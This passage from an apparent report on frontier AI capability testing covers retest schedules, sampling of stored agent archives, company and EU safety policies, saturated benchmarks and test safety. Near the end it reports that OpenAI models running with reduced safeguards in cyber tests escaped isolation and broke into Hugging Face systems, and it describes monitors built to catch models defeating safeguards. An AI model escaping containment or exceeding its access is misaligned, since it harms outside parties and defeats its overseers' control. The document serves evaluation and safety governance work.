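- **Fewer safeguards.** Jin and colleagues found that filters outside the model silently blocked up to 78.6% of exchanges in their tests. A tester who goes through the same filters measures the protection around the model as well as the model's ability.

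Only fine-tuning requires examples of the skill, so developers can supply the other kinds of help without knowing what they are looking for.

Developers don't always make full use of even the simplest methods for bringing out what a model can do. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged, in a review of its first year under its own safety policy, that some tests had not let the model reason step by step or used the best of several answers, but it judged the risk of seriously underestimating the model's capabilities to be low. Google DeepMind warns that other people may put much more effort into bringing out a model's capabilities than the company puts into assessing them. This is another reason to set alert thresholds well below the dangerous level.

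### When to test again

Developers can schedule tests by growth in compute, by the calendar, or by changes in what a model can do. Anthropic's 2024 policy combined the first two, requiring a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for improvements in efficiency) or six months of accumulated improvements from later training.

A compute rule adjusts to the pace of development. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows fourfold in about 7.6 months. If progress becomes twice as fast, to 81-fold a year, fourfold growth takes 3.8 months. But the rule would miss gains like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, which came from changes to the scaffold alone.

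A calendar rule doesn't depend on what caused an improvement, but the amount of improvement between tests can vary. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' time horizons in hacking were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over six months, time horizons would become 1.7 times as long at the earlier rate and 2.4 times as long at the later one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, so a safety margin based on either would have been too small.

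Google DeepMind checks for changes in ability after finishing a post-training run. It looks at a checkpoint's size, origin and general benchmark scores, among other things, and may run quick versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It runs a full assessment if the model has improved enough to undermine the company's reasons for considering it safe. This approach can detect improvement from any cause, but only if it shows up in something the company checks, so it could miss an unlisted skill that may grow while the general scores barely change.

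For an open-ended system, the safest schedule is to test when any of these limits is reached and before the system gets new tools, a larger memory or more access. Developers also need to test during development instead of waiting until release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that, after tests over the previous few days, it could no longer rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

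OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September, more tests had convinced the company that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. If the company had tested only just before release, its staff would have worked with the model for longer before they knew this.

### Which stored agents to test

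An archive may contain thousands of agents. Testers need to test more than the highest scorers, because a low scorer may have strong descendants or skills that nobody measured. Sampling at random gives every agent in the archive a chance of being tested.

If a share $p$ of a large archive has a capability, and testers examine $n$ members at random with a perfect test, the chance that they miss it is

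$$P(\text{miss})=(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of the agents have the capability, testing 100 of them misses it 37% of the time and testing 300 misses it 5% of the time.

If 300 members of the archive are tested and none shows the capability, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the archive has it. An archive of 10,000 could still contain about 100 capable agents, and one may be enough to cause harm or to pass the skill to its descendants.

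The formula applies when testers draw agents independently from the whole archive. Suppose 10,000 agents form 100 families of 100, and all the members of one family, and no other agents, have the capability. Testing 300 agents drawn at random misses it 5% of the time. Testing three whole families also takes 300 tests but misses it 97% of the time, because all members of a family give the same result. Testing one agent from each family takes only 100 tests and is certain to find it.

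Real families won't be so uniform. If each family contained exactly one capable agent, testing one random member of each would miss them all 37% of the time, while testing one whole family would always find a capable agent. But agents inherit most of their code from their parents, so spreading tests across families is usually better. Testers can also include the highest scorers, the agents that developers plan to use, and any that behave unusually.

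Testers are also more likely to miss the capability if their test is imperfect. If the test detects the capability in only half of the agents that have it, $p$ in the formula falls from 1% to 0.5%. Testing 100 agents then misses the capability 61% of the time, and testing 300 misses it 22% of the time. Testers would need to test about 600 agents to bring the chance of missing it down to 5%.

Giving an agent more attempts helps if its failures are due to chance. An agent that succeeds in 30% of attempts, as Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones, has a 70% chance of failing a single attempt but only about a 3% chance of failing all of ten independent attempts. Repetition doesn't help much if every attempt lacks a tool the agent needs.

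The test may also flag agents that don't have the capability. Suppose it detects half of the capable agents and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a sample of 300 agents, three of them capable, testers would expect it to flag 1.5 capable agents and three others. About two thirds of the alarms would be false, so testers would need a more careful test before acting on them.

### What companies and the EU require

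Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's framework and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) are the companies' current written policies for severe risks. Developers can also voluntarily follow the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Document | Dangers it lists | Timing of assessments |
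|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | A public report every three to six months, with extra updates for much more capable models |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, stealth | Before a new frontier model's first external release, and again after important changes |
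| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Before releasing a new frontier model, and after unexpectedly large gains |
| EU code, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Before release and at trigger points set by the developer, with reports on its most capable models updated at least every six months |

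Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing a Risk Report every 3-6 months. Each report must cover the evidence about the models' capabilities, including test results, but the policy sets no interval for the tests. The policy no longer includes the fourfold compute rule. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models.

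Google DeepMind requires a full assessment "prior to the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model." It can exempt low-risk releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers.

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at its "High" capability level, and also during development for models at its "Critical" level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued for structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run." The company was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

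Some developers don't set a schedule for testing. METR, a research non-profit, compared 12 earlier policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found rules on how often to test in all but three, those of Cohere, xAI and Nvidia.

Only the EU code clearly requires dated forecasts. It requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their existing models have reached, and to explain their assumptions and uncertainty. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds require a less explicit forecast of how far a model could improve before its next assessment. OpenAI's rules depend on the level a model has reached.

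Anthropic tried to build a forecast into its first policy, which required a sixfold buffer in compute between current models and a dangerous threshold. It found that its techniques could not predict such a buffer confidently, and in 2024 it replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect models. The current policy requires neither, but each report must explain how the company will continue to monitor the risks.

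The EU code comes closest of these documents to requiring a search for capabilities that nobody listed. It calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, the limits of a model's abilities and emergent properties. But this testing is part of assessing risks that the developer has already identified, so a developer might test a model's hacking ability thoroughly and never look for an unrelated danger. The code does separately require developers to look for risks beyond the four it names.

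Google DeepMind writes that "we continue to assess whether there are other risk domains", but sets no date or method. OpenAI keeps a separate list of areas where it is still studying the threat, which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* calls "future-facing research categories", but someone has to think of a capability before it can go on that list.

Anthropic requires each report to explain how the company chose which catastrophic risks to assess. But a list of thresholds can leave out an important capability even after a model has shown it. None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy specifically concerns cyberattacks, although Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in hacking. Anthropic tests for hacking anyway.

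The EU rules also apply only to some models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's obligations under the AI Act, depends on legal thresholds for training compute, while its Preparedness Framework does not. A compute threshold is a poor way to find unexpected skills in small models or skills that come from a better scaffold. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has a rule for sampling an archive of stored agents.

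### Saturated tests and false alarms

Tests can become too easy soon after researchers build them. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt, even with a small token budget. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, so AISI could not tell how quickly the model's success rate would fall on longer ones. A saturated test can still show that a model is dangerous, even if it can't distinguish between the strongest models, as Epoch AI found with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

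Saturation also makes it harder to show that a model is below a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic added that confidently ruling out this level of capability was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

Some alarming results come from tests that are easier than the real-world tasks they stand for. AISI's cyber ranges have no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it plans to use ranges with monitoring and real-time responses.

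Scoring can also introduce errors. Jin and colleagues used a language model to judge answers and compared its scores with those of three experts. On a 100-point scale, it rated the harmfulness of answers 18.4 points higher than the experts did, which could cause false alarms if a developer applied a fixed threshold to the scores. It also rated the models' resistance to persistent users 23.8 points higher, which could hide a weakness. The judge ranked answers in roughly the same order as the experts, so Jin and colleagues use it to compare models and not to measure absolute risk.

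When a broad test finds a capability nobody anticipated, the developer has no agreed threshold for how much of it is too dangerous. A company that wants to release the model may then set the threshold above the model's level. Developers could reduce this risk by deciding on a procedure beforehand, such as limiting access to the model until outside experts have assessed the new capability.

### The cost of testing, and tests that do harm

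Testing an archive thoroughly can take a lot of compute. Giving 300 agents ten attempts each at a task, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, could use 300 billion tokens. A first test limited to 2.5 million tokens per attempt could use a fortieth as many, but it will miss agents that need more tokens to succeed.

Testing more often can also make the tests worse. Anthropic extended its interval from three months to six in 2024 because the shorter one had forced its teams to spend their time running evaluations instead of improving them. It had also completed one set of evaluations three days late, and it reports that the delay allowed better elicitation. But a longer interval gives an unexpected skill more time to develop before anyone looks for it.

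Monitoring can cover some of the time between tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that examines a model's internal activity at every token and sends suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. These look for acts such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. They could therefore catch a model using an unlisted skill for one of these acts, but not a skill it never used. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved its safeguards, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

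Tests can do harm. In 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards in cybersecurity tests escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had decided how closely to monitor the test based on a forecast of the ability being tested.

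Developers must decide how securely to run a test before they know its result, so they have to isolate the model as though it might do much better than expected, especially when they have removed its refusals and given it powerful tools. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for code written by its models, and separates risky work from the internet so that a single breach isn't enough to give a model internet access. Isolation also limits what testers can learn, because a model can't show skills that depend on people or services missing from the simulation. Testers can add realistic copies of these, but only of the ones they think to include.
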